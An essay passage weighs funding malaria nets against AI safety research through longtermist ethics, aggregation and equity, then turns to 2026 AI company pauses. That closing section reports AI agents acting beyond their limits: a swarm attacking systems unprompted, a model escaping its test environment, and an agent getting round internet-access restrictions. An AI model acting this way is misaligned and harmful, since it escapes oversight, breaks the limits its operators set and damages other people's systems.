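Greaves and MacAskill ask whether their view would excuse atrocities, such as the use of the guillotine in the French Revolution if the revolution had good long-run effects. They think it would not, for two reasons. First, constraints against such acts are absolute or nearly so, or at least take more than a good expected result to override. Second, there is almost always another way to achieve about as much good without breaking the constraint. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

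They think the principle applies most clearly to choosing where to give a fixed charitable budget and which career to pursue. They are less sure about how large the charitable budget should be, or how much a whole society should spend on the far future, because in those cases the argument might demand too much of people now alive. They reply that even if morality limits how much it can ask people to sacrifice, rich societies and most of their members are far below that limit.

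Equality can enter this scheme in two ways. If inequality makes an outcome worse, it already counts in deciding which option is best. But if citizens have a right to equal treatment from their government, a minister who ignores that right may be breaking a serious constraint, in which case the principle doesn't apply.

### Whether enough value creates an obligation

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen argues against the 2019 principle with a well-known example. Jones is lying under electrical equipment at a television station and getting painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that has an hour left. Many people think the rescuers ought to free him, no matter how many viewers this annoys.

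Yet with enough viewers, leaving Jones where he is may be the better outcome. It would be better to spare many people a pain slightly milder than his than to spare Jones alone, and better still to spare a much larger crowd a pain slightly milder than that. After enough steps, the pain is no worse than the annoyance of missing a match. If each outcome is better than the one before, sparing enough viewers that annoyance is better than sparing Jones. So the rescuers still ought to free Jones, however much value is at stake.

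A critic might repeat the same steps using "ought" and conclude that the rescuers ought to leave Jones there. Mogensen replies that even if you ought to do A rather than B, and B rather than C, it doesn't always follow that you ought to do A rather than C. Suppose a runaway train is heading for five people. You ought to turn it towards one woman, whom it will kill, rather than let it kill the five. You ought to let it kill the five rather than push her into its path, even if she would survive with terrible injuries. But it is false that you ought to turn the train rather than push her, because pushing her is better for her and worse for nobody.

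The example, which weighs a life against annoyance, shows that the 2019 principle isn't true in general. But a board choosing between nets and AI research has lives at stake on both sides, because an AI catastrophe would kill people, and Mogensen agrees that the example doesn't settle such cases. A rule that always preferred one certain rescue to slightly improving any number of other people's chances of survival would require a government to treat one dying patient rather than save millions by vaccinating a population.

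Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, is more critical, observing that the principle is most convincing when each person on the larger side has at least as much to lose as anyone on the other, as when a lie saves ten lives. A grant that slightly improves everyone's chances isn't obviously such a case, at least for people who accept partial aggregation, the view that smaller claims can together outweigh a larger one only if each is large enough compared with it.

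Greaves and MacAskill answer that such views risk ruling out duties that people clearly have, in at least some cases, to fight in a war or to vote. A Briton who chose to fight in the Second World War would have made almost no difference to any particular person's chances, and the same is true of someone who chooses to vote. But Greaves and MacAskill concede that nobody in their examples passes up a chance to save many identifiable people.

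Mogensen's main objection is that if we make life in, say, 2312 much happier, the people alive then won't be better off than they would have been without our help. Small changes in timing affect which children people conceive, so a policy that changes the next few centuries also changes who will live after them. Without our help, the people alive in 2312 would never have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

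Southan gives an example in a *Summary* of the paper. Hiroko can have a mildly happy child, a different and gloriously happy child, or no child, and she would be equally content with any of these. It is permissible for her to have the mildly happy child rather than none, and to have no child rather than the gloriously happy one. So it is hard to see why it would be wrong to have the mildly happy child rather than the gloriously happy one, even though the second would be better. If she faced the same choice repeatedly, she could apparently make the same decision each time, so even an arbitrarily large loss of total happiness would not create an obligation to choose otherwise.

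To explain this, Mogensen borrows a distinction from the philosopher Joshua Gert. A reason has justifying strength if it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible, and requiring strength if it can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. For example, you may break a promise to meet a friend for lunch in order to attempt a rescue at great risk to your own life. If you had made no promise, you could also stay at home playing video games instead of attempting the rescue. But you may not break the promise to play video games. The chance to save a life at great risk to your own can therefore justify breaking the promise, although it can't require you to give up your games.

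Mogensen suggests that the value of creating happier people gives us a reason that can justify an act but does nothing to make it required. The reason's justifying strength is proportional to the value, so on his view a huge benefit can strongly justify acting.

Southan denies that anyone must work for the far future, but he thinks it may have enough justifying strength to permit people to neglect their duties to those alive now. His view therefore protects present duties less than it might seem to. He adds that this excuse is available only to people who actually work for the far future. If the board withholds nets because of the future and then spends the money on a new headquarters, it has no excuse.

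Greaves and MacAskill answer the non-identity objection with the example of climate change. Almost all its expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. Yet governments clearly ought to act. Mogensen can explain part of this duty, because he suggests that we are obliged not to create lives full of suffering. But many people in a hotter world would have lives that are well worth living, though worse than the lives people could have had with less warming, and his view does not easily explain why governments must act for their sake.

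### Whether the duty to help has limits

Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher with a chapter in *Essays on Longtermism*, edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), rejects the principle for a different reason. The principle assumes that whenever we could do more good, we have a duty to do it unless a constraint or prerogative stands in the way. She thinks the duty to help is inherently limited. People should help others often enough, but they have no general duty to choose what is best for others, even when doing so would be only a small sacrifice. On this view, a woman who gives regularly to a local hospice has done her duty, and she doesn't need to justify not funding AI research by showing that it would have been too great a sacrifice.

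Kant's readers disagree similarly about the duty of beneficence. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* defends the reading that people may sometimes pass up a chance to help in order to pursue their own interests, which a stricter reading forbids.

Defenders of the stakes-sensitivity principle answer with cases in which helping requires no personal sacrifice. Suppose a stranger is drowning and your finger is already resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. It would be appalling to lift your finger without pressing the button because your own cause is music. Now suppose there is another button that would give money to the arts, and you can use only one. Some people might think you could choose the arts. But hardly anyone would think so if the lifeguard button would also prevent a genocide. Even if people have some freedom to choose whom they help, that freedom seems to shrink as the stakes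 rise.

This objection is strong against unlimited latitude but weaker against a limit that only very large and fairly certain benefits can overcome, because the buttons always work and a research grant probably won't. The objection also allows for extra reasons to help people one has a relationship with, which are part of Unruh's view.

The same defenders have another reply, which doesn't depend on duty. A good person deciding where to send a large donation wants to choose well, even if several choices would be permissible. If one choice would do far more good and nothing else counts heavily against it, she has most reason to make it, whether or not we call it her duty. Unruh anticipates this reply and asks what difference the future stakes make if sacrifices for present people and for future people both go beyond duty. The defenders answer that the stakes affect which choice is better,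 and that a conscientious donor cares about that.

A critic can object that perhaps we should add up everyone's benefits to decide which outcome is best, but not to decide how strong our reasons for acting are. Then extremely good consequences might give us only a fairly weak reason to act, which a constraint could outweigh. This objection goes further than Mogensen's own view. The defender responds that it leads to strange attitudes. If you ought to keep a promise but should prefer, all things considered, the world in which you break it, then you should hope to fail in your duty and regret succeeding. The critic can avoid this by counting the broken promise itself when comparing the two worlds. But it is then unclear why the good consequences should count for less as reasons than they do in that comparison.

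The appeal to moral ambition works well for uncommitted money, because it gives the board a reason to prefer the fast grant even if Unruh is right that it has no duty to do so. But the appeal doesn't support step 5, in which the board sets duties aside. An employer who goes beyond her duty by giving generously to charity must still pay her employees' wages.

### When constraints yield, and how small chances count

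The board could appeal to threshold deontology to justify breaking a constraint. Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Threshold deontologists add that each constraint may be broken once keeping it would allow enough harm. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to save two, but perhaps not to save thousands. The threshold is lower for less serious constraints. For example, *Outline of the Dual Value Theory* defends mandatory reporting of certain infectious diseases, even though it infringes patients' privacy in a limited way.

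Critics often object that any exact threshold is arbitrary. If saving 1,000 lives justifies killing someone, why doesn't saving 999? Defenders of a threshold can reply that many distinctions have vague boundaries, such as the one between a child and an adult. A harder question is whether AI grants meet the threshold when they offer a tiny reduction in the chance of a vast harm.

Suppose the board thinks it may defraud its donors only if doing so saves at least 10,000 lives. Under the adviser's forecast, the fast grant saves an expected 43,600, so the fraud is permitted if expected lives count toward the threshold. But the grant's chance of averting the catastrophe is only about 5.5 in a million, so the board would almost certainly defraud its donors without saving anyone. The result also depends on a leverage estimate that nobody can check. If that estimate is ten times too high, the expected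 number of lives saved falls below the threshold and the fraud is forbidden.

The board could instead require a good chance that breaking the constraint will prevent the harm. Then no single grant would ever justify fraud, which seems right. But this rule has odd results when many people act. If each of 100,000 acts would lower the probability of an otherwise certain catastrophe by five in a million, together they would halve it, yet the rule would forbid every one of them. A threshold deontologist might answer that people should then decide on the whole plan together, perhaps through a government, rather than each break a constraint based on a private estimate. Greaves and MacAskill are closer to the stricter rule, since they say that a good expected result is not enough to justify violating a serious constraint.

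On either version, the board has to count the harm that the fraud would prevent rather than the total danger. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 800 million lives, but the fast grant would remove only a tiny part of that danger. People who say that extinction is too important for ordinary scruples often count all 800 million.

Even where no constraint applies, small probabilities pose a problem for the argument. Suppose you can save 1,000 people for certain, or take a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion (a billion billion). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the 1,000 people will die. If expected value always decides what we ought to do, anyone can win the argument by describing a large enough benefit, however unlikely it is. Philosophers call this problem "fanaticism", and Greaves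 and MacAskill consider it one of the most plausible ways their case could fail.

One of their two replies draws on work by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a long series of gambles that begins with a modest but certain benefit. Each later gamble has a slightly lower chance of success but a much larger prize, so it seems better than the one before. If every step is an improvement, the final gamble, with its tiny chance of an enormous prize, is better than the certain benefit. To avoid that conclusion, you have to say that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for a slight fall in the chance of winning it, which seems too timid. The argument shows that rejecting fanaticism means accepting this timidity, although some people will think that is the better choice.

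Their other reply is that the probabilities in their argument aren't that small. People wear seat belts on a 500-mile drive and helmets on a 35-mile bicycle ride, though each trip carries only about a one in a million risk of death. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a one in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. That chance is ten times as high, so they argue that a society wouldn't be fanatical to act on it.

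A single donor who gives $10,000, by contrast, has a one in ten billion chance of averting the catastrophe if the effect is proportional to the money, and it is hard to find ordinary decisions that depend on chances that small. Greaves and MacAskill tentatively think our intuitions about whole societies are more reliable here than our intuitions about minute probabilities. The board's $100 million falls between these two cases. The fast grant's 5.5 in a million chance is higher than the risk that leads people to buckle their seat belts, but the value of a seat belt is much better established.

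### What short timelines add

The adviser's forecast raises the fast grant's chance of preventing a catastrophe from 3.5 to about 5.5 in a million, but the same 8 billion lives are at stake. So if a danger of this size can override a principle, it could already do so before the forecast. The forecast can matter only by making the board's action more likely to help or by leaving the board with fewer other options.

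Short timelines do let the argument rest on people who are already alive. If AI might kill everyone in 2030, nearly all the victims are alive today, whereas a catastrophe in 2130 would kill almost nobody alive today. Preventing the deaths of people alive today would clearly be good for them, so Mogensen's argument from the non-identity problem has no force in the 2030 case. The argument also doesn't depend on whether it is good to create additional happy people, or on how strong the rights of distant generations are. Floris (2026) argues that those rights are less stringent than the rights of people alive now, but still strong enough to make respecting them a moral priority.

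But leaving out future generations makes the stakes far smaller. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill assumed that the expected number of future people is at least a quadrillion (a million billion). The table compares the fund's options with and without these people. It counts a future life that extinction would prevent as equal to a life saved, and it leaves out any distant effects of the nets. It uses both the fast grant's invented figure and Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, scaled down from $1 billion to $100 million.

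| Who counts | Chance that $100 million averts the catastrophe | AI grant: expected lives | Nets: expected lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | About 5.5 in a million | 43,600 | 20,000 |
| People alive now | 1 in a million | 8,000 | 20,000 |
| A quadrillion future people | About 5.5 in a million | About 5.5 billion | 20,000 |
| A quadrillion future people | 1 in a million | 1 billion | 20,000 |

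If the board counts future people, the AI grant comes out ahead by a factor of at least 50,000, and even a very large error in the estimate of the grant's leverage would not change the ranking. If the board counts only people alive today, the grant comes out ahead by a factor of about 2.2 on the optimistic estimate and behind on the cautious one, so the board can't also claim that the grant is so much better that the details don't matter.

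Another advantage of counting only the living is that it limits the problem of small probabilities. A grant can then save at most 8 billion lives, so a chance below the break-even figure of 2.5 in a million can never beat the nets. If the calculation included a quadrillion future people, a one in 50 billion chance would be enough to match the nets.

Short timelines can also remove alternatives. Suppose the board has pledged all its money but could honestly raise another $100 million over three years. If AI is twenty years away, it can keep its pledge and fund the safety research later. If AI is two years away, it may have to choose between them. This weakens Greaves and MacAskill's reply that there is usually a harmless way to do about as much good. Their other reply, that a good expected result is not enough to justify breaking a serious constraint, is equally strong on either timeline.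 Even with only two years, the board could ask another funder to pay for the research, or ask the clinics to release it from part of its pledge.

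## Equality and priority for the worst off

Under the adviser's forecast, the fast AI grant saves an expected 43,600 lives and the nets save 20,000. In those totals, a banker in Zurich and a toddler in rural Congo count equally. An egalitarian might object that the AI grant does not narrow the gap between them. A prioritarian might say that the toddler's life should count for more because she is worse off. Someone else might suspect that the board takes her claim less seriously than it would take the banker's. Short timelines affect each of these objections differently.

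### Gaps between people

Egalitarians have a reason to prefer bed nets to work on AI safety, because malaria mostly kills children in poor countries. But it is hard to care only about inequality. If AI killed everyone, no inequality would remain, and nobody would think that made the catastrophe any better. So egalitarians must also care how well people fare, and must weigh a smaller gap in health against a slightly better chance of survival for everyone.

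The board should judge the fast grant's effect on equality by whom the research protects, even though the grant pays the salaries of well-off researchers. A hospital in a poor district also pays its surgeons far more than its patients earn, and the patients still benefit.

AI could also create larger gaps between people than any that exist today, especially if a handful of people ended up controlling almost everything, a danger Forethought's researchers included in their estimates. Anyone who cares about equality has a reason to work against that, and short timelines make the work more urgent. But both of the board's AI grants aim to stop AI from killing people, and neither addresses this problem.

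### Extra weight for the worst off

Suppose the board decides that saving a life among the world's poorest people counts *w* times as much as saving an average life. The nets then score 20,000 × *w*. An AI catastrophe would kill rich and poor alike, so the lives saved by an AI grant have an average weight of 1.

| Probabilities (short, medium, long) | Best AI grant | Expected lives saved | Nets are better if *w* is above |
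|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | Slow | 33,600 | 1.68 |
| 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | Fast | 43,600 | 2.18 |

A board that sets *w* at 2 should buy nets before it hears the adviser and fund AI research afterwards, even though its values haven't changed. With a *w* of 3, it should buy nets in both cases. If it became certain of short timelines, it would expect the fast grant to save 64,000 lives, and it should then buy nets only if its *w* exceeded 3.2. So short timelines can change a prioritarian's choice, but only if her *w* falls within a fairly narrow range.

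Giving the AI grant's beneficiaries an average weight is a simplification. It assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone and that every life saved is an equally large benefit before weighting. If the research mainly protected people in rich countries, their average weight would be lower and the case for funding nets would be stronger.

Prioritarianism doesn't determine how large *w* should be. Many people would much rather give $100 to a poor family than to a rich one, but would be shocked by a lifeboat crew that rescued poor passengers first, so they might set *w* at 1 for saving lives. But malaria mostly kills small children, and someone who dies at three has had a much worse life as a whole than someone who dies at sixty, whatever their incomes. An AI catastrophe would kill small children too, but most of its victims would be older. A prioritarian who looks at whole lives could therefore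 easily set *w* above 2.18.

The comparison also depends on the estimate of leverage. If the fast grant achieves half as much as the board thinks, nets are better under the new forecast whenever *w* is above 1.09.

### Equal treatment

A foundation's board can give everyone's claim equal consideration and still choose to fund AI research. But it fails to treat people equally if it lets a forecast of short timelines weaken some claims but not similar ones. Suppose the foundation cites the forecast when it stops paying for malaria nets, but keeps funding an art museum in its home city. A forecast that justifies ending children's protection from malaria would also justify ending the museum's funding.

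Governments face a stricter version of this demand. If a minister closes rural clinics to pay for an AI safety institute, every citizen gains a little safety, but the people who already get the least from the state bear the whole burden. She could avoid much of the unfairness by funding the institute from general taxation. The rural patients could agree that the country needs the institute and still object that only they had to give up their clinics for it.

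A series of choices can also be unfair even when each one looks reasonable. *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, an essay on the political philosophy blog Justice Everywhere, discusses the "Far-Future Priority Objection". It cites estimates that, counting future generations, a $100 donation saves 0.025 lives if spent on bednets and a trillion if spent on preventing an AI takeover. Comparisons based on such estimates always favor future generations over people in need today. If many donors reason this way for long enough, they could move a large share of resources away from low-income countries.

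Someone who expects AI by 2030 can fairly reply that the shift will be temporary, if the forecast is right. But if 2030 passes and the forecast moves to 2035, the same people will have to wait again.

### Small claims and large ones

All the calculations so far add up benefits to different people. Those who accept partial aggregation limit such sums. They would save one person from death rather than cure any number of headaches, but would let one person die to save ten others from severe disability, because that is bad enough to compare with death.

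Heikkinen uses two cases to show how partial aggregation conflicts with longtermism. In one, Lisa has $1 million that a will reserves for medical treatment in the United States. She can save one person's life, or set up a foundation that will treat at least a million people for minor ailments over hundreds of years. Under partial aggregation, she should save the life, but a longtermist who simply adds up benefits should favor the foundation.

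Heikkinen suggests that the survival of humanity resembles Lisa's foundation. Survival would allow a vast number of future people to exist, but this is plausibly a smaller benefit to each of them than escaping extreme poverty is to someone alive today. Short timelines weaken the comparison, because an AI catastrophe in 2030 would also kill people who are already alive, each of whom has as much to lose as a child with malaria.

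The other case is closer to the board's. Sarah can give $1 million either to GiveDirectly, a charity that would pass it on to about a thousand very poor households, or to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI. The research has a tiny chance of greatly benefiting an enormous number of people. Heikkinen thinks the most plausible versions of partial aggregation favour the cash transfers, because a sure benefit gives someone a stronger claim than a tiny chance of a similar one.

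In the fund's case, suppose the nets, which save 20,000 lives, reach 40 million people. Each person's chance of death then falls by 1 in 2,000. Under the original forecast, the slow grant lowers the chance of death for each of 8 billion people by about 4 in a million, a reduction roughly 120 times smaller. If a claim counts against a rival only when it is at least a tenth as large (an invented threshold), the board should disregard the 8 billion small claims and buy nets.

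The adviser's forecast doesn't change this result. Even if the board were certain of short timelines, the fast grant would lower each person's risk by only 8 in a million, about a sixtieth as much as a net would. An AI grant would have to save an expected 400,000 lives, twenty times as many as the nets, for each person's claim to be a tenth as large as a net recipient's.

### Chances or outcomes

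The above case for nets is based on *ex ante* claims, which depend on each person's chances before anyone knows the outcome. The board could instead measure *ex post* claims, which depend on what eventually happens to people.

Heikkinen defends the ex ante approach with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A government must vaccinate a million children or all of them will die. It has two vaccines:

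- Vaccine A works for 99% of children. The other 10,000 will die, and nobody can tell who they are.
- Vaccine B works for everyone except 10,000 children with a particular gene. It will certainly kill them, and doctors know who they are.

Most people would choose vaccine A. The ex ante view explains this choice, because every child faces a 1% risk under A, whereas some children face certain death under B and so have a very strong claim against B. A view that considers only ex post claims gives no reason to prefer either vaccine, since ten thousand children die either way.

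However, the argument for nets may fail if the board measures claims ex post. The nets save 20,000 of the 40 million people who get them and make no difference to most of the others. The slow grant will probably make no difference to anyone, but it has about a 4 in a million chance of saving 8 billion people. Everyone whom either option actually saves has a whole life at stake, so their claims are equally large and partial aggregation allows the board to add them. If the board weights each possible outcome by its probability, the slow grant is better, because it saves an expected 33,600 lives and the nets save 20,000.

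An ex post view can also favour nets if the board gives less weight to a claim the less likely it is that *anyone* will turn out to have it. Some children will almost certainly owe their lives to the nets, whereas there is only a 4 in a million chance that anyone will owe their life to the slow grant. So a board that cares about outcomes must also decide how to treat unlikely ones.

The ex ante approach also has a weakness, because it makes the strength of people's claims depend on what the board knows. Suppose a new map shows that 1 million of the 40 million people live in villages with especially severe malaria, and that half the lives saved will be in those villages. Each villager's chance of being saved by a net is then 1 in 100, and their claims are twenty times as strong as before. But the nets will save the same people with or without the map. Heikkinen acknowledges that the ex ante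 view may face problems when decision-makers could learn more about who the victims will be.

Partial aggregation also runs into problems with repeated choices. Suppose fifty funds like the board's could each buy nets for a different 40 million people, and that both nets and AI research work just as well at this larger scale. If each fund decides alone and measures ex ante claims, it should buy nets. But if all fifty decide together, AI research would lower everyone's chance of death by about 210 in a million, compared with 500 in a million for each person who would get a net. The smaller claims are over two-fifths as large as the bigger ones, so they count, and the funds should choose the research because it would save an expected 1.68 million lives, against 1 million for nets. It seems odd that the right choice should depend on whether the funds decide separately or together.

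Heikkinen follows Frick in treating the strength of individual claims as one consideration among several, so the strongest claim shouldn't always win. In Sarah's case, Heikkinen assumes that the AI donation's expected value is higher, but not overwhelmingly so.

The fund fits that description if the board counts only people alive today, since the best AI grant saves about twice as many lives as the nets. Partial aggregation then gives the board a respectable reason to choose nets. If the board also counts a quadrillion future people, the AI grant's advantage becomes enormous, and a view that weighs several considerations might favour the grant. But most of that advantage would come from people who would otherwise never exist, whose claims Heikkinen thinks are weaker.

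### The egalitarian case for work on AI risk

Egalitarians also have reasons to work on AI risk. Extinction would kill the poor as well as the rich. In a smaller catastrophe, the poor would probably suffer most. If someone used AI to start a pandemic, a wealthy family could stay at home for months and pay for private treatment, while a street vendor would have to keep working to eat. Poor countries also have fewer hospital beds, and during Covid-19 most of them waited longer for vaccines.

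Suppose the fast grant would help to prevent such a pandemic rather than extinction, and would still save an expected 43,600 lives. If more than 46% of the people saved were as poor as those who receive the nets, the grant would save more of the poorest than the nets would, and no value of *w* would favour nets. If the danger is extinction, only a small share of the people saved are among the very poorest, so a high enough *w* does favour nets.

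Law, Syropoulos and Earp (2024) note in *Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* that an extreme form of longtermism would permit people to neglect or even harm large parts of today's population for the sake of a large enough number of future people. They propose a "multigenerational bioethics" that draws on several ethical traditions and considers both present needs and future risks. This approach rules out ignoring either present or future people, but it would allow the board to divide its $100 million in many different ways.

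### Whether the worst off should want AI sooner

So far the board has treated the arrival date as fixed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive, and concludes that concern for the worst off favours an earlier date. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and superintelligence might find a way to prevent ageing.

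In his simplest model, people can expect to live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives them about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching immediately is better than never launching if

(1 − risk of failure) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

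People could also delay the launch while researchers make it safer, but some would die waiting. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years. These delays grow to 2.6 and 11.3 years if people discount future years of life by 3% a year. In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once researchers have a finished system to study. The best plan in that model is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for between a few months and a few years.

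The best date varies from person to person. The table applies Bostrom's undiscounted formula to people with different life expectancies, again assuming that the risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Expected years left without superintelligence | Immediate launch is best if the risk is below | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 5 | 65% | None |

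A gravely ill person may not live to see a safer AI launch, so she should accept a gamble that would be reckless for a healthy teenager. People whose lives are miserable also have less to lose and more to gain. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the interests of both groups, which moves the best launch date for everyone together earlier. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though poor countries have younger populations.

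The argument depends on who counts as worse off. If the worst off are those who have lived the fewest years so far, young people get extra weight, and they generally benefit from waiting. Bostrom rejects this measure. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless treated, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim to the dose just for having lived fewer years so far.

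Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view that living far beyond about seventy adds little to a person's life. This view favours a significantly later launch, because the old would have little to gain and the young could lose the decades that make up a full life. Bostrom replies that extra years in old age often bring illness and loneliness today, but would be worth much more if superintelligence restored people's health.

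The model also assumes that everyone gets the 1,400 years. But poor people might wait decades for treatments against ageing, or never get them. They would then face the same risk of dying in a failed launch for a much smaller benefit. If a poor person gained only 20 years, the highest risk worth accepting for her sake would fall from 97% to 33%. Bostrom's paper doesn't address how countries would share the benefits, but the answer could reverse his prioritarian conclusion.

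One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, whom another commenter identified as Jan Kulveit, also objected online that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy and the world to go on. He also complained that the model lets a social planner, rather than the patient, decide about the surgery. Bostrom answered that people who love their children may want a later launch, but people who love their elderly parents may want an earlier one. He added that patients can make their own decisions about surgery and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs.

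Another reader objected that leaving out future generations largely determines the paper's answer, and that by the same reasoning people in earlier centuries should have gambled humanity's survival on very slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse this perspective as the whole truth, but thought it might be part of a more complicated view. Counting future generations can change the answer, as his 2003 work shows, because even very long delays can then be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

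Even if Bostrom is right, his argument isn't an objection to the board's AI grants. Successful safety research would let people launch superintelligence sooner and at lower risk, which is what his model recommends. The argument counts more heavily against funding campaigns to delay AI. It also supports buying nets. If we should hurry because some of the worst off will soon die, we should also value nets, which can save some of them this year without endangering anyone else.

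### Whether AI risk draws resources from present harms

Some critics think that attention to AI catastrophe comes at the expense of people AI is already harming. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire, Bélisle-Pipon and colleagues argue that headlines about existential risk divert attention from the fair distribution of AI's risks and benefits. They also see a conflict of interest when leading figures from technology companies dominate public debate about AI ethics. They would rather people worked with the communities AI has left behind.

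A fund with a fixed budget has to choose between AI safety and, say, lawyers for people whose benefits an algorithm has wrongly stopped. It is much less clear that worrying about catastrophe makes society do less about present harms overall.

In one version of the argument, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, which distracts people from the harm AI does today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. The release of ChatGPT may have increased investment, which may then have made people more worried about existential risk. Even if talk of existential risk did increase investment, that wouldn't necessarily distract people from present harms.

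The best evidence on public attention comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, PNAS, 2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits, and then said how worried they were about different risks. They were much more worried about immediate risks than existential ones. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms.

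These results are good evidence that frightening headlines don't make ordinary readers forget about present harms. But the experiments measured concern, not how resources are allocated. A person can worry about two problems at once, but a foundation can't spend the same dollar on both, and a parliament has limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on how people humanise AI, also notes that the findings don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

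The evidence from individual organisations is mixed. The reported shift of 80,000 Hours towards AGI probably led some people to choose AI careers over work on global poverty. But Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, is also sharply increasing its giving to global health. Neither example shows what these organisations would have done if nobody had worried about AI catastrophe.

The two aims don't always compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harm AI already does to societies can make other existential risks worse. For example, if AI-generated falsehoods lead people to distrust health officials, patients suffer now and the next pandemic becomes harder to contain. Money spent on that problem could both help today's patients and reduce the risk of catastrophe. None of the board's three proposals offers this option.

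## Responsibility for creating the danger and the deadline

The board has compared what its money could achieve but hasn't asked why a charity should pay to make AI safe at all. Suppose an arsonist sets fire to a house with a family inside. A passer-by with a ladder ought to help, even though he didn't start the fire. If the ladder burns, the arsonist owes him a new one. The arsonist has *causal responsibility* because he created the danger, and the passer-by has *remedial responsibility*, a responsibility to put things right, because he is able to.

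If responsibility for AI danger is causal, the companies that build dangerous systems and the investors who profit from them should pay to reduce it. If responsibility is remedial, whoever can reduce the danger most effectively should pay, which might be a government, a university or the board. Who pays affects the families who need nets. If an AI company pays for the fast grant's research, the board can still buy nets, and together they save an expected 63,600 lives (43,600 from the research and 20,000 from the nets). If the board pays for the research, nobody buys the nets and the expected total is 43,600.

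People can owe compensation for harm they did not intend. A quarry owner who blasts rock carefully and still cracks a neighbour's wall should pay for the repair, because he chose to take the risk and keeps the profit. An AI company may likewise owe compensation even though, unlike an arsonist's, its work is legal and could do a lot of good. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster, and argues that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern it. If he is right, the builders bear more responsibility than they would if nobody could change the odds.

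*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, quotes Amodei as saying that AI companies should be liable, in proportion to their fault, for harms they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. On a strict reading, a company that took reasonable care and still caused a disaster would owe nothing, unlike the quarry owner. Other people share the fault too, such as a donor who helped to found an AI company.

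### Deadlines of one's own making

A builder tells his investors that a new hotel will open in June. In May he says there is no time to test the fire alarms. He could open in July, so the shortage of time doesn't excuse skipping the tests. He also may not take the alarms from the school next door on the grounds that his guests are arriving soon.

The same reasoning applies to an AI company that cuts its safety tests short because a launch is close, or asks charities to abandon other work because its next system is nearly ready. If the company can postpone the date, it has chosen to be short of time.

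People who cause an emergency may sometimes take drastic steps to deal with it. A driver who carelessly hits a cyclist may borrow a stranger's car without asking if that is the only way to get her to hospital in time. He owes the stranger for the use of the car, but it would be worse to let the cyclist die. Unlike the builder, he can't postpone anything. The argument from self-made deadlines therefore works only against people who can still move the deadline, and not against the board, which has no control over when AI arrives.

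### How far companies chose the pace in 2026

Two months after the letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, Amodei (2026) linked to it and took up the same theme in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on companies to improve their systems more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

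Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when AI systems were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argued that an extra year or two of safety work could now greatly reduce the risk.

| When | Company | What it held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Training of its most advanced systems | An unreleased model escaped from its test environment |
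| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A series of security failures |
| November | Anthropic | The start of training for its next model, until at least January | No incident, according to Amodei |
| Announced 30 November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones, for 14 days | Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period |

Heath (2026) reports the August pause in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI said that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* ("OpenAI backs Anthropic's call to slow down AI") reports that the failures behind the September pause included unauthorised access to government websites and an agent that got round limits on its internet access and reached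 a public chatbot. It adds that it was unclear whether the pause was still in force.

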